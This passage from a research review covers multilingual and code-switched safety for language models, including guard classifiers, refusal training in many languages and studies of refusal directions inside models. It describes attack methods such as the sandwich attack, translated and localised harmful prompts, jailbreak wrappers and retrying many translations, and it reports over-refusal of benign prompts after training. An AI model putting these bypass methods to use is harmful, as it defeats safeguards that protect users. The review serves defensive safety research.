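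DuoGuard allows a closer comparison because the PolyGuard and MrGuard studies both tested it on versions of MultiJail. It scored about 90 in English in both studies, but fell to 71 on prompts that mixed two languages (MrGuard) and 53 on prompts that mixed ten (PolyGuard). The figure of 53 assumes that the PolyGuard paper swapped two of DuoGuard's columns, as it appears to have done. The labels also differ between the studies. Yang and colleagues tested the same classifiers on both kinds of prompt in 2024, but published the two-language results only as graphs.

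The two-language results matter more to a developer worried about ordinary bilingual users. Ten-language prompts are more relevant to deliberate attacks, but attackers can also mix languages in other ways, such as the sandwich attack, which hides a harmful question between harmless ones in another language. When the MrGuard team hid MultiJail prompts between harmless Vietnamese questions, Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 77.1 to 8.7, which corresponds to catching about 5% of the harmful prompts. MrGuard's F1 fell from 96.5 to 92.4. Llama Guard 3 had lost little when the languages alternated within a sentence, so the harmless questions may have lowered its score more than the change of language did.

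*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) translates each prompt into English before classifying it. The system checks for the sandwich pattern and translates the pieces one by one. On 100 sandwich prompts, half safe and half unsafe, it labelled 83 correctly, while Llama Guard 3 labelled 62 correctly. The training data are translations from 132 languages, and the paper describes no code-switched text among them. The test doesn't measure how well the system translates a sentence that mixes two languages.

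### Training on naturally mixed text

PolyGuard, MrGuard and X-Guard show how classifiers perform on mixed text, but not whether training on it would help. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which presents a classifier from Singapore's GovTech, provides better evidence on this. The classifier's training data consists of 26,207 texts, about 78% of them comments from Singaporean forums. All the Chinese, Malay and Tamil in the data occurs within naturally mixed Singlish.

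LionGuard 2 uses an OpenAI model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and a small network trained to label the embeddings. Training the network takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. On the Singlish part of RabakBench, a Singaporean safety benchmark, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1, compared with 64.0 for OpenAI's moderation service and 55.2 for Llama Guard 3.

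The most relevant experiment varied the training data. The average F1 was 80.3 with local comments alone, 45.3 with public English datasets alone, and 81.5 with both. Tan and colleagues relabelled the English data with their own harm categories, so different definitions of harm are unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between the first two scores. But the gap could also reflect the Singaporean slang, topics and insults in the local comments, or the size of the English set, which may have been much smaller, since it makes up only about 15% of the final mixture. To isolate the effect of code-switching, they would have needed the same comments rewritten in standard English.

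In the same study, fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on about 31,000 Singlish sentences raised its score on Singlish from 55.2 to 89.8. It is again unclear how much of the gain came from learning the language, because the classifier also learned local slang and GovTech's harm categories.

Much of LionGuard 2's ability comes from the embedding model, which the team did not train. When they replaced it with other embedding models and trained the small network on the same texts, the Singlish score ranged from 44.6 to 64.2. A developer who copied the method for another language would need an embedding model that already represents that language well.

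LionGuard 2 also scored 87.8 and 78.4 on the Chinese and Malay parts of RabakBench, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. In Tamil it scored 66.6, below Google's service at 73.4. Training on Singlish alone gave a Tamil score of about 51, so the added English data seem to have helped. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to the Singlish data instead cut the Tamil score to 23.1. After reading some of the translations, Tan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini had softened the insults or missed their context.

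PolyGuard did well when trained mostly on translated data, so translation does not always make a classifier worse. Its data was translated into higher-resource languages, and human annotators judged that the translations nearly always preserved whether a text was harmful. Insults in forum slang are probably harder to translate than typical chatbot prompts.

A more recent classifier, *IndicGuard* (2026), was trained on data that includes culturally adapted examples. It scored about 84 to 87 on prompts in English and seven Indian languages, including Hindi and Tamil. Each score is for a single language, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle everyday mixtures of Hindi and English.

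### What carries over to refusal training

Much of the data could be used for both moderation classifiers and refusal training. A developer who already has mixed-language prompts labelled harmful or benign would only need to add refusals for the harmful prompts and helpful replies for the benign ones. Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite some of the forum comments as chatbot queries, which would suit refusal training better than raw comments. They have released part of this set.

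Translation errors affect moderation classifiers as well as chat models. If a translator removes the harm from a prompt but the "harmful" label remains, a classifier trained on that example learns to flag a harmless prompt, and a chat model learns to refuse it.

The classifiers' gains in F1 do not carry over to refusal by chat models. A classifier only has to label the harm, but a chat model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. PolyGuard's score of 83.6 for "response refusal" measures how well the classifier detects refusals in another model's answers, not how well a model refuses harmful requests. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues lists MrGuard and LionGuard 2 as safety alignment methods alongside the refusal training on Singlish, but neither classifier changes the chat model it protects.

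A classifier can still make the product much safer. Suppose a chat model gives harmful answers to 30% of harmful mixed-language prompts, and a classifier blocks 90% of those prompts before they reach the chat model. If the two models' errors are independent, the rate of harmful answers falls to 3%. The real rate would probably be higher, because wording that causes one model to miss the harm may cause the other to miss it too. The rate would still be 30% without the classifier, so developers have to test the chat model alone to find out whether refusal training worked.

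## Tests on languages and harms left out of training

Nobody appears to have properly tested whether code-switched safety fine-tuning carries over to languages and harms left out of training. The CSCL safety test used only languages from the training text, and Lim and colleagues tested their Singlish model outside Singlish only on ToxiGen, which is in English. The best evidence comes from three 2026 studies, which trained models on prompts written entirely in one language and so apply to code-switched training only by analogy.

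### A grid of tests

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on prompts that mix English and Korean, and all the harmful ones are about fraud or drugs. The developer could use four kinds of test prompt to measure how well the training generalizes to other languages and harms.

| Language of the test prompt | New fraud prompts | Weapons prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English and Korean, mixed | Does the model handle new wording? | Does refusal carry over to a new harm? |
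| Swahili | Does refusal carry over to a new language? | Does it carry over to both at once? |

Each cell also needs matched benign prompts. If training taught the model to refuse any prompt in a language it handles poorly, its attack success rate in Swahili would fall to zero, which would look like perfect transfer. Testing a Swahili question about how to report a forged cheque alongside a request for help forging one would reveal this over-refusal.

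The developer should run the whole grid of tests before and after training, and also on a comparison copy of the model trained on the same prompts in English.

### How held-out material gets into training

When prompts are translated, versions of the same prompt can accidentally end up in both the training and test data. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned each original English prompt, or seed, in their training collection into as many as 15 harmful versions in each of 44 languages, or up to 660 in all. They split the collection by seed, so that all versions of a seed were on the same side. A random split would have left nearly every test prompt with hundreds of close variants in the training data.

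Related languages make held-out tests harder to interpret. Neuwinger and colleagues held out Bosnian, among other languages, but their training data include Croatian and Serbian, which Bosnian speakers can read without difficulty. Good results in Bosnian are therefore little reason to expect good results in Basque, which has no known relatives.

A developer who trains on code-switched mixtures like those in CSRT and then tests on Javanese has not held Javanese out, because some of the words in the mixtures are Javanese. If a test prompt mixes English with Swahili and the harmful words are in English, a model can refuse it without understanding any Swahili, so the harmful content should be in the held-out language. Developers can also delete the Swahili words and run the prompt again to see whether the English alone is enough to cause a refusal.

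### MSafeTemp and the gap in current models

Well-trained models often refuse to translate harmful prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues' dataset, MSafeTemp, avoids these refusals by first having a language model replace the words that make a prompt harmful with labelled gaps. For example, one English prompt asks a chatbot to play a recruiter who rejects women over 35. Without the group and the trait, it is a harmless template that a model will translate into Swiss German.

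The model then fills the gaps in the new language. It uses generic harmful words to make what the study calls a translated prompt, in which the recruiter rejects older people. It uses local references to make a culturally localised prompt, in which the recruiter rejects asylum seekers, and harmless words to make a matched benign prompt. Judge models from another model family check each step.

The training collection covers 44 languages and starts from 2,500 prompts in WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, with 2,000 used for training and 500 for testing. A separate test-only collection starts from 200 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. It covers 60 languages, including 16 that are absent from the safety training data.

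The HarmBench collection also provides the most recent broad measure of the language gap. The table shows results for eight open models before any training on MSafeTemp. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates, and all values are percentages.

| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised | Benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
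| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |

Only some language models now have this gap. Qwen3.5-27B, from Alibaba, almost never gave a harmful answer in any language, and it refused few benign prompts. Tested only in English, Olmo-3.1-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, would have seemed one of the safest models in the table, because it gave no harmful answers to the original prompts. But it gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated prompts, and to about 25% of those in Albanian and Bengali.

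Llama-3.3-70B had a higher attack success rate in English than in translation. That rate alone cannot show whether the model refused more often in other languages or understood the prompts less well. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the 70-billion-parameter Apertus did no better on translated prompts than the 8-billion-parameter one. All the models in the table are open, so the results provide no evidence about the systems behind ChatGPT or Claude.

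Even when the rate of harmful answers is low, an attacker can still get one by trying many translations. Each HarmBench request has roughly 870 translated versions. For 42% of the requests that Qwen3.5-27B refused in English, at least one version drew a harmful answer. Some of these successes are probably mistakes by the judge model. If it wrongly marked one answer in a thousand as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, it would record at least one false success for more than half of all requests. Two other judge models agreed only moderately with it about which answers were harmful (Cohen's kappa of 0.40 and 0.46).

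Jailbreak instructions also widen the gap for some models. When Neuwinger and colleagues wrapped a sample of localised prompts in such instructions, the attack success rate against Apertus-v1.5-8B was 24.6%, compared with 1.8% for localised prompts without them.

### Training in 44 languages and testing in 60

Neuwinger and colleagues then fine-tuned several smaller models on MSafeTemp, using SFT followed by DPO. The full SFT mix has about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals, 201,000 benign prompts with helpful answers, and 1.85 million general instructions. The researchers used the full mix to train Apertus, a Swiss model that all three of them also worked on. They trained Olmo and Llama on a sample of 400,000 examples.

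The table gives attack success rates on translated prompts before and after both stages, in percent.

| Model | WildGuard test seeds, trained languages | HarmBench, trained languages | HarmBench, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.5 → 0.5 | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 15.1 → 0.8 | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5 → 0.8 | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |

Most of the safety gain extended to languages left out of training. On HarmBench, training removed 87% to 89% of the harmful answers in trained languages and 78% to 87% in held-out ones. The WildGuard collection does not cover the 16 held-out languages, so there is no result in those languages for the kinds of prompt used in training.

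After training, Apertus was still much more vulnerable in Zulu and Hausa than its averages suggest. Its attack success rate was 9.7% in Zulu (down from 12.4%) and 6.9% in Hausa (down from 11.1%), while the other 14 held-out languages averaged 1.4%, close to the trained ones. The rate fell much further in three African languages that were in the training data: Amharic (from 31.8% to 1.3%), Yoruba (from 26.7% to 1.2%), and Swahili (from 13.9% to 1.4%). For Apertus, transfer was therefore weakest in the kind of language where it is most needed, but training directly on such languages worked. Llama's highest rate after training was also in Zulu, at 6.4%, though it had fallen from 26.9%.

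Relatedness between languages explains only part of the transfer. Llama's attack success rate fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian, although the training data included no language related to either. A model's prior proficiency in the held-out language may matter more, but attack success rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

Olmo's rate in Amharic is similarly hard to interpret, because it rose from 5.8% to 23.1% even though Amharic was a training language. Perhaps Olmo could hardly write Amharic at first and learned enough from the training to give harmful answers, but checking this would require a comprehension score.

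The study compares each model before and after training. This doesn't show that all 44 languages were necessary, because training on English refusals alone might have produced much of the same fall. It also doesn't show what would have happened if the same prompts had mixed languages.

### What happened to benign prompts

Because every template has benign versions, MSafeTemp can also measure whether the training made models refuse more benign prompts. These are the percentages of benign HarmBench prompts each model refused.

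| Model | Test language | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | English | 20.8 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Apertus-8B | Others | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | English | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Others | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Others | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |

Olmo became safer partly by refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones, in languages other than English. An English-only test would not have shown this. The averages for other languages combine those used in training with those held out, so they don't show whether the model refused especially often in the held-out languages.

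DPO reduced over-refusal here but caused a great deal of it in the Singlish study. The difference probably comes from the training data, because Neuwinger and colleagues also included benign prompts, pairing each helpful answer with an unnecessary refusal. For Apertus, such pairs made up 53,184 of the 58,272.

The over-refusal figures may be too high. Fluent speakers with experience in AI safety or content moderation checked a sample of prompts and agreed with only 65% of the benign labels, against 91% of the harmful ones. They thought some of the softened or fictional prompts were still harmful, and a model is arguably right to refuse those. In a closer check of Apertus and Llama, most of the refusals after SFT were also partial or hedged.

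The training also lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Llama's score fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, while Apertus's fell by about 12 points and Olmo's by about 7.

### English alone or many languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) includes the comparison with English-only training that MSafeTemp lacks. Its dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages and 14 categories of harm. A language model wrote the prompts separately in each language, so they are not translations of one another. Every prompt is harmful and comes with a preferred refusal and a harmful answer to avoid.

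Krasnodębska and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 with DPO, starting from versions in which other developers had disabled refusals. This makes the effect of the training easy to see, but restoring refusals may be easier than teaching them for the first time. The next table gives average attack success rates, in percent, on RefusEU's test prompts. They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource.

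| Training languages | Training pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training on English alone is not enough, and that training on all twelve languages worked best for both models. Their table supports this only for the larger model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the twelve-language run did worse, with an overall average of 3.5% compared with 2.5% for the English run, which used a twelfth of the data.

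After English-only training, the smaller model often stopped answering in the user's language, so a Slovak speaker might get a safe refusal in English but be unable to read it. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

The larger model's twelve-language run covered more languages than its English run and used twelve times as many examples, so either difference could explain its success. Single-language runs on the smaller model help separate these explanations. Krasnodębska and colleagues used the same number of training pairs for each language and tested each of the twelve resulting models in all twelve languages.

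On average, models trained on one language gave harmful answers to 3.2% of prompts in that language and 10.3% of prompts in the other eleven. Training in the test language therefore helped when the amount of data was the same. Much of the benefit still carried over to other languages, since the rate before training was 59.4%. Extra data seems to have added nothing for the smaller model, since training on all twelve languages did no better (3.5%) than training on 2,889 pairs in the test language.

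The results depended heavily on the training language. The English-trained model averaged 2.7% on the other eleven languages, and the Latvian-trained model averaged 22.0%. Even on Latvian prompts, English training did better (6.2%) than Latvian training (8.1%). Training on Lithuanian, the closest living relative of Latvian, left the rate on Latvian prompts at 13.8%. Krasnodębska and colleagues found better transfer between related languages, and the Spanish and Portuguese results fit that pattern, but the strength of the training language could matter more than its relatedness.

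For the larger model, English-only training left rates of 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Adding five more high-resource languages reduced the Slovenian rate to 11.1% without any Slovenian examples. These runs don't show whether covering more languages helps when the amount of data stays fixed. A run with 2,889 pairs spread evenly over the twelve languages would test this.

All of RefusEU's training pairs favour a refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public model trained on RefusEU, and its attack success rate averaged 0.0% across MultiJail's nine non-English languages, eight of which are absent from RefusEU. This could be excellent transfer, or the model could have learned to refuse almost anything. MultiJail has no benign prompts, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

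### Self-distillation and the Swahili result

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report one of the worst published results for a held-out language in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. They trained models on harmful prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them on MultiJail's ten languages. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 had an attack success rate of 94.9% both before and after DPO.

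The figure sounds worse than it is, because Qin and colleagues count an answer as a successful attack if it is unsafe or invalid, and Qwen 3 writes very poor Swahili. They break down the rate for one of their own methods, which reduced it to 63.8%. Invalid answers made up 57.1 points of that and unsafe ones only 6.7. The answers behind the 94.9% rate after DPO may well be mostly invalid too.

Llama 3 is the better test because it gave few invalid answers, according to Qin and colleagues. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail, in percent.

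| Model and training | Arabic (trained) | Bengali (trained) | Korean (held out) | Javanese (held out) | Swahili (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B), none | 12.7 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 19.7 | 94.9 |
| Qwen 3 (8B), DPO | 8.9 | 15.6 | 10.5 | 23.2 | 94.9 |
| Qwen 3 (8B), self-distillation | 1.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 17.5 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B), none | 11.4 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 39.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3 (8B), DPO | 9.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 53.3 |
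| Llama 3 (8B), self-distillation | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 11.1 | 6.0 |

DPO carried over well from Llama's training languages to Korean and Javanese but poorly to Swahili, so testing on any one of these held-out languages alone would have been misleading. Self-distillation carried over to all three, which shows that transfer to Swahili was possible.

In self-distillation, a model learns from itself. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali together with its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The copy in training, the student, sees only the Bengali. Training makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's, with the loss

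$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t\, D\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x, x^*, C, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

- $x$ is the prompt in the target language and $x^*$ is its English version.
- $C$ is the instruction to reason in English.
- $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$, and $L$ is the length of the answer.
- $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token.
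- $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.
- $w_t$ is a weight, which is large where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's favourite token a low probability.

The results in the table are from the version in which the teacher writes the answers during training. Llama's Swahili rate fell further, to 4.1%, in another version where the student writes the answers and the teacher only supplies the probabilities.

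The method needs translated prompts but no written refusals, which suits lower-resource languages. It can only transfer what the model already does in English, so a model with weak English refusals would gain little.

Qin and colleagues also checked whether the model kept its general abilities. On MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, Llama 3 scored 48.2% before training, 46.6% after self-distillation and 41.5% after DPO. It scored only 17.7% after SFT, so SFT's low attack success rate in Javanese (6.4%) may be partly due to damage to the model. MMMLU also doesn't measure whether a model refuses benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

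Self-distillation would be easy to try on code-switched prompts, though none of the results above came from such prompts. The student would see a request in a mixture of English and Bengali, and the teacher would see the same request in English.

### New prompts, new categories and local harms

RefusEU's test prompts are new, but they come from the same 14 categories as its training prompts, which makes them an easier test than prompts from categories left out of training. The model trained only on English had learned to refuse these categories in English, so its failures in Slovenian are due to the language.

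HarmBench is a somewhat harder test for models trained on MSafeTemp. Its prompts come from a different source and are short, direct requests, whereas nearly all the WildGuard seeds are long attempts to trick the model. This may be why attack success after training was higher on HarmBench than on the WildGuard test seeds, even in the same languages. But the two collections share many kinds of harm. Financial crimes, for example, make up 8.0% of WildGuard and 8.7% of HarmBench. Malicious code and biochemical misuse are much more common in HarmBench, though that doesn't mean they are new to the model.

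None of the three studies removed a whole harm category from training in its main experiments. RefusEU would make this fairly simple because its test set has 100 prompts per category in every language. A developer could train 14 models, leaving a different category out of each, and test each model on the category left out.

A model may also fail to recognise local harms, such as a regional slur or an extremist group that rarely appears in its training data. Neuwinger and colleagues had a language model list local groups, events and institutions for nearly every language, and used these to localise the prompts. On average, this made attacks on most of the larger models less successful, as the table of current models shows. In some languages, however, localisation made attacks more successful. Apertus-v1.5-8B gave harmful answers to 11.1% of the translated prompts in Hausa and 38.6% of the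 localised ones.

Localising a prompt also tends to change its wording, so Neuwinger and colleagues ran a further test in twelve languages with fixed wording, filling gaps in the prompts with either generic words or local references. Apertus-8B gave harmful answers to 11.2% of the generic prompts and 13.1% of the local ones, and Olmo-3.1-32B to 14.0% and 13.3%. Local references hardly changed how often the models gave harmful answers, but they did change which requests got them. Of the requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one version, fewer than half did so in both.

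They conclude that localised prompts reveal failures that translated prompts miss. This may be true, but the test compares generic words with local ones, not two sets of generic words with each other. Elsewhere in the study, most harmful answers came from templates that succeeded with some generic words and failed with others, so results would probably also differ a good deal between two generic sets.

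Training did seem to carry over to local harms in held-out languages. The attack success rate on localised prompts in these languages fell from 13.7% to 0.1% for Apertus and from 10.5% to 1.3% for Llama. The training data included localised prompts for other languages, so the models had been trained on this type of prompt, but not for these languages. This is the closest any of the three studies comes to testing an unfamiliar harm in an unfamiliar language.

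The result calls for caution, partly because the localised prompts may be easier to refuse. They come from only the 27% of HarmBench templates that had a suitable place for a local reference. In Hausa, for instance, Apertus gave no harmful answers to localised prompts after training, but still gave them to 6.9% of the translated ones. Zulu has no localised prompts. Human reviewers rated the cultural details 4.46 out of 5, but they covered only Chinese and ten European languages, so nobody in the study checked whether the Hausa references made sense to a Hausa speaker.

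Code-switching also suits prompts about local harms, because bilingual people often keep a local name or insult in its own language when the rest of the sentence is in English. MSafeTemp's templates could produce such prompts with little extra work. A developer would leave the template in English and fill its gaps with words from the other language, using harmful words in one version and harmless words in the matching version.

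## What model internals suggest about transfer of refusal

MSafeTemp's refusal training transferred well to most held-out languages, but for Apertus it had much less effect in Zulu and Hausa. Several 2026 studies examine model internals to find out why refusal is weak in some languages. None of them involved training on code-switched safety data, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether such training would transfer to new languages.

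### Three explanations

A model may answer a harmful request in Khmer because it does not represent the request's meaning, because it represents the meaning but not the harmfulness, or because it represents both and still does not refuse. These explanations predict different results for held-out languages.

| Failure | Signs of it | Prediction for a held-out language |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The model answers benign prompts badly too | Refusal carries over only if the model can already read the language |
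| Recognition | The model answers benign prompts well, but harmful and benign prompts look alike inside it | Refusal carries over only if the model connects the language's words for harm with those it was trained on |
| Action | Harmful and benign prompts look different inside the model, but it answers both | Training in a few languages could improve refusal in many |

Code-switched training would be most promising for action failure. If all languages share one link between detecting harm and refusing, training on prompts that mix English and Korean could strengthen that link for Khmer too. With the other two failures, mixed text might still help by teaching the model what foreign words mean, but mostly for the languages in the mixture.

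Refusal can fail for different reasons in different languages. The Qwen 2.5 model that Lemofouet and colleagues tested could barely write Hausa, which suggests that refusal failed in Hausa because the model didn't understand the requests well enough.

### The case for action failure

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages. In six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba), they refused 43.9% of harmful prompts and 9.8% of harmless ones.

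A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Aziz and colleagues compared the activations for harmful and harmless prompts to find a "harmfulness direction", and scored each prompt by how far its activation lies along it:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

- $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ at a chosen layer, taken at the last token.
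- $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ are the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts.
- $v$ is the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one, scaled to length 1.
- $s(x)$ is the prompt's harmfulness score.

They computed the direction from the high-resource languages alone, then scored prompts in the other languages. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

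A drop in scores can prevent refusal even when harmful and harmless prompts remain easy to tell apart. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 6. In English, harmful prompts score 8 to 10 and harmless ones 1 to 3. In Khmer, harmful prompts score 4 to 5 and harmless ones 0 to 2. The scores still separate the two kinds of Khmer prompt perfectly, but the model refuses none of the harmful ones because they all score below 6.

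To correct for this, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's activations. The system strengthens the harmfulness signal when the classifier labels a prompt harmful and removes it when the label is harmless. The model's weights stay the same. The researchers first trained the classifier on high-resource languages only, then added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The table gives average refusal rates, in percent, for the six low-resource languages.

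| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, no target-language examples | Harmful, 64 examples | Harmless, original | Harmless, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 28.8 | 55.1 | 62.7 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 70.3 | 84.3 | 90.8 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 32.5 | 24.3 | 48.0 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Average | 43.9 | 54.5 | 67.2 | 9.8 | 12.7 |

With the 64 examples, the method closed about half of the gap between low- and high-resource languages, and refusals of harmless prompts rose by only 3 points. In the results without target-language examples, which are more relevant to held-out languages, Qwen and Gemma improved a good deal and Llama got worse.

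The researchers also gave the classifier examples in one low-resource language and tested it on the others. The classifier's F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.91 for Gemma whether or not the example and test languages matched. For Llama, it was 0.80 when they matched and 0.63 when they didn't. If code-switched training works through the same signal, it may therefore carry over between languages better in some models than in others.

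The contrast in the paper's title is too sharp, because a lower harmfulness score could equally be read as a weaker representation of harm. The paper's more careful conclusion is only that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

Some of the remaining failures also had little to do with the threshold. With 64 examples, the classifier had correctly flagged 67.8% of the harmful prompts that Qwen still answered, but strengthening the signal did not make Qwen refuse them. For Gemma, the classifier had flagged only 6.3% of such prompts, so a better classifier would fix most of its remaining failures.

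The study doesn't rule out comprehension failure either. A model might detect harm from one familiar word, such as "bomb", without understanding the rest of the request. In Yoruba, the original Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether a prompt was harmful. Aziz and colleagues did not score comprehension, and some of the answers they counted as failures to refuse may have been confused rather than harmful.

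*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* also supports the action-failure explanation. It reports that the refusal mechanism is present but that harmful prompts in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa do not activate it. The paper proposes applying the English refusal direction while the model runs.

### Weak signals in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much weaker signals in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took questions from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a safe model should decline, and had native speakers correct the translations and write versions suited to the local culture. They then measured how much of the English refusal signal remained in each language:

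$$\text{retained signal} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{en}}$ is the average activation for harmful English prompts minus the average for safe ones, and $r_{\ell}$ is the same difference in language $\ell$. The result is 100% if the two differences are identical, 0% if they are unrelated, and negative if they point in opposing directions. These are the percentages for the direct translations.

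| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Only Llama in Swahili kept more than a tenth of the English signal. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results.

This study and the one by Aziz and colleagues both tested Qwen 2.5 and Llama in Swahili and Amharic, and their results seem to conflict. If the retained signal is zero or negative, harmful prompts score no higher on average than safe ones along the English direction. But Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts usually scored higher, even in the weakest low-resource cases.

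The studies used different prompts and found the direction differently, with Oppong and colleagues using English alone and Aziz and colleagues pooling ten languages. They also used different layers, which probably doesn't explain the disagreement for Qwen (16 and 15) but might for Llama (16 and 10). Running both methods on the same prompts would help resolve the disagreement.

Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence about what causes refusal, because they changed the signal and saw refusals change. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

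Even so, Oppong and colleagues also favour action failure. They found that, within each language, the signals for translated and culturally adapted prompts were almost identical, and they concluded that models encode the concepts without passing them to the refusal mechanism. This is weak evidence, because the two sets are versions of the same questions and the calculation subtracts the same safe prompts from both. The signals would probably look alike even if the model had not registered any harm.

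The models' answers suggest more than one kind of failure. Mistral gave a coherent, harmful answer to one Swahili prompt, so it clearly understood the request, though it may not have detected the harm. In Twi, native speakers found that a version of Qwen adapted to African languages copied prompts and inserted Bible verses, and that the standard Qwen 2.5 switched into French, Wolof and Yoruba. These look like comprehension failures, which refusal training alone is unlikely to fix.

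### Bashkir, Belarusian and Tajik

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested an earlier claim that the English refusal direction works in every language. She translated harmful and harmless prompts into Bashkir, Belarusian and Tajik and ran them on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, with English and Yoruba for comparison. In the table, "complied" means the model did not refuse a harmful prompt, so confused answers can be counted too. The separation score is near 1 when harmful and harmless prompts form distinct groups inside the model and near 0 when the groups overlap.

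| Language | Complied (%) | Separation | Complied with English refusal signal added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 | 43 |

Adding the English signal almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only about halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. Aziz and colleagues found a similarly limited effect in the smaller Qwen model, which still answered many flagged prompts after they strengthened the signal.

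The low separation scores are consistent with recognition failure, but they don't contradict the results of Aziz and colleagues. The score reflects every difference between the prompts, including topic and length, so two groups can overlap by that measure and still differ clearly along one direction.

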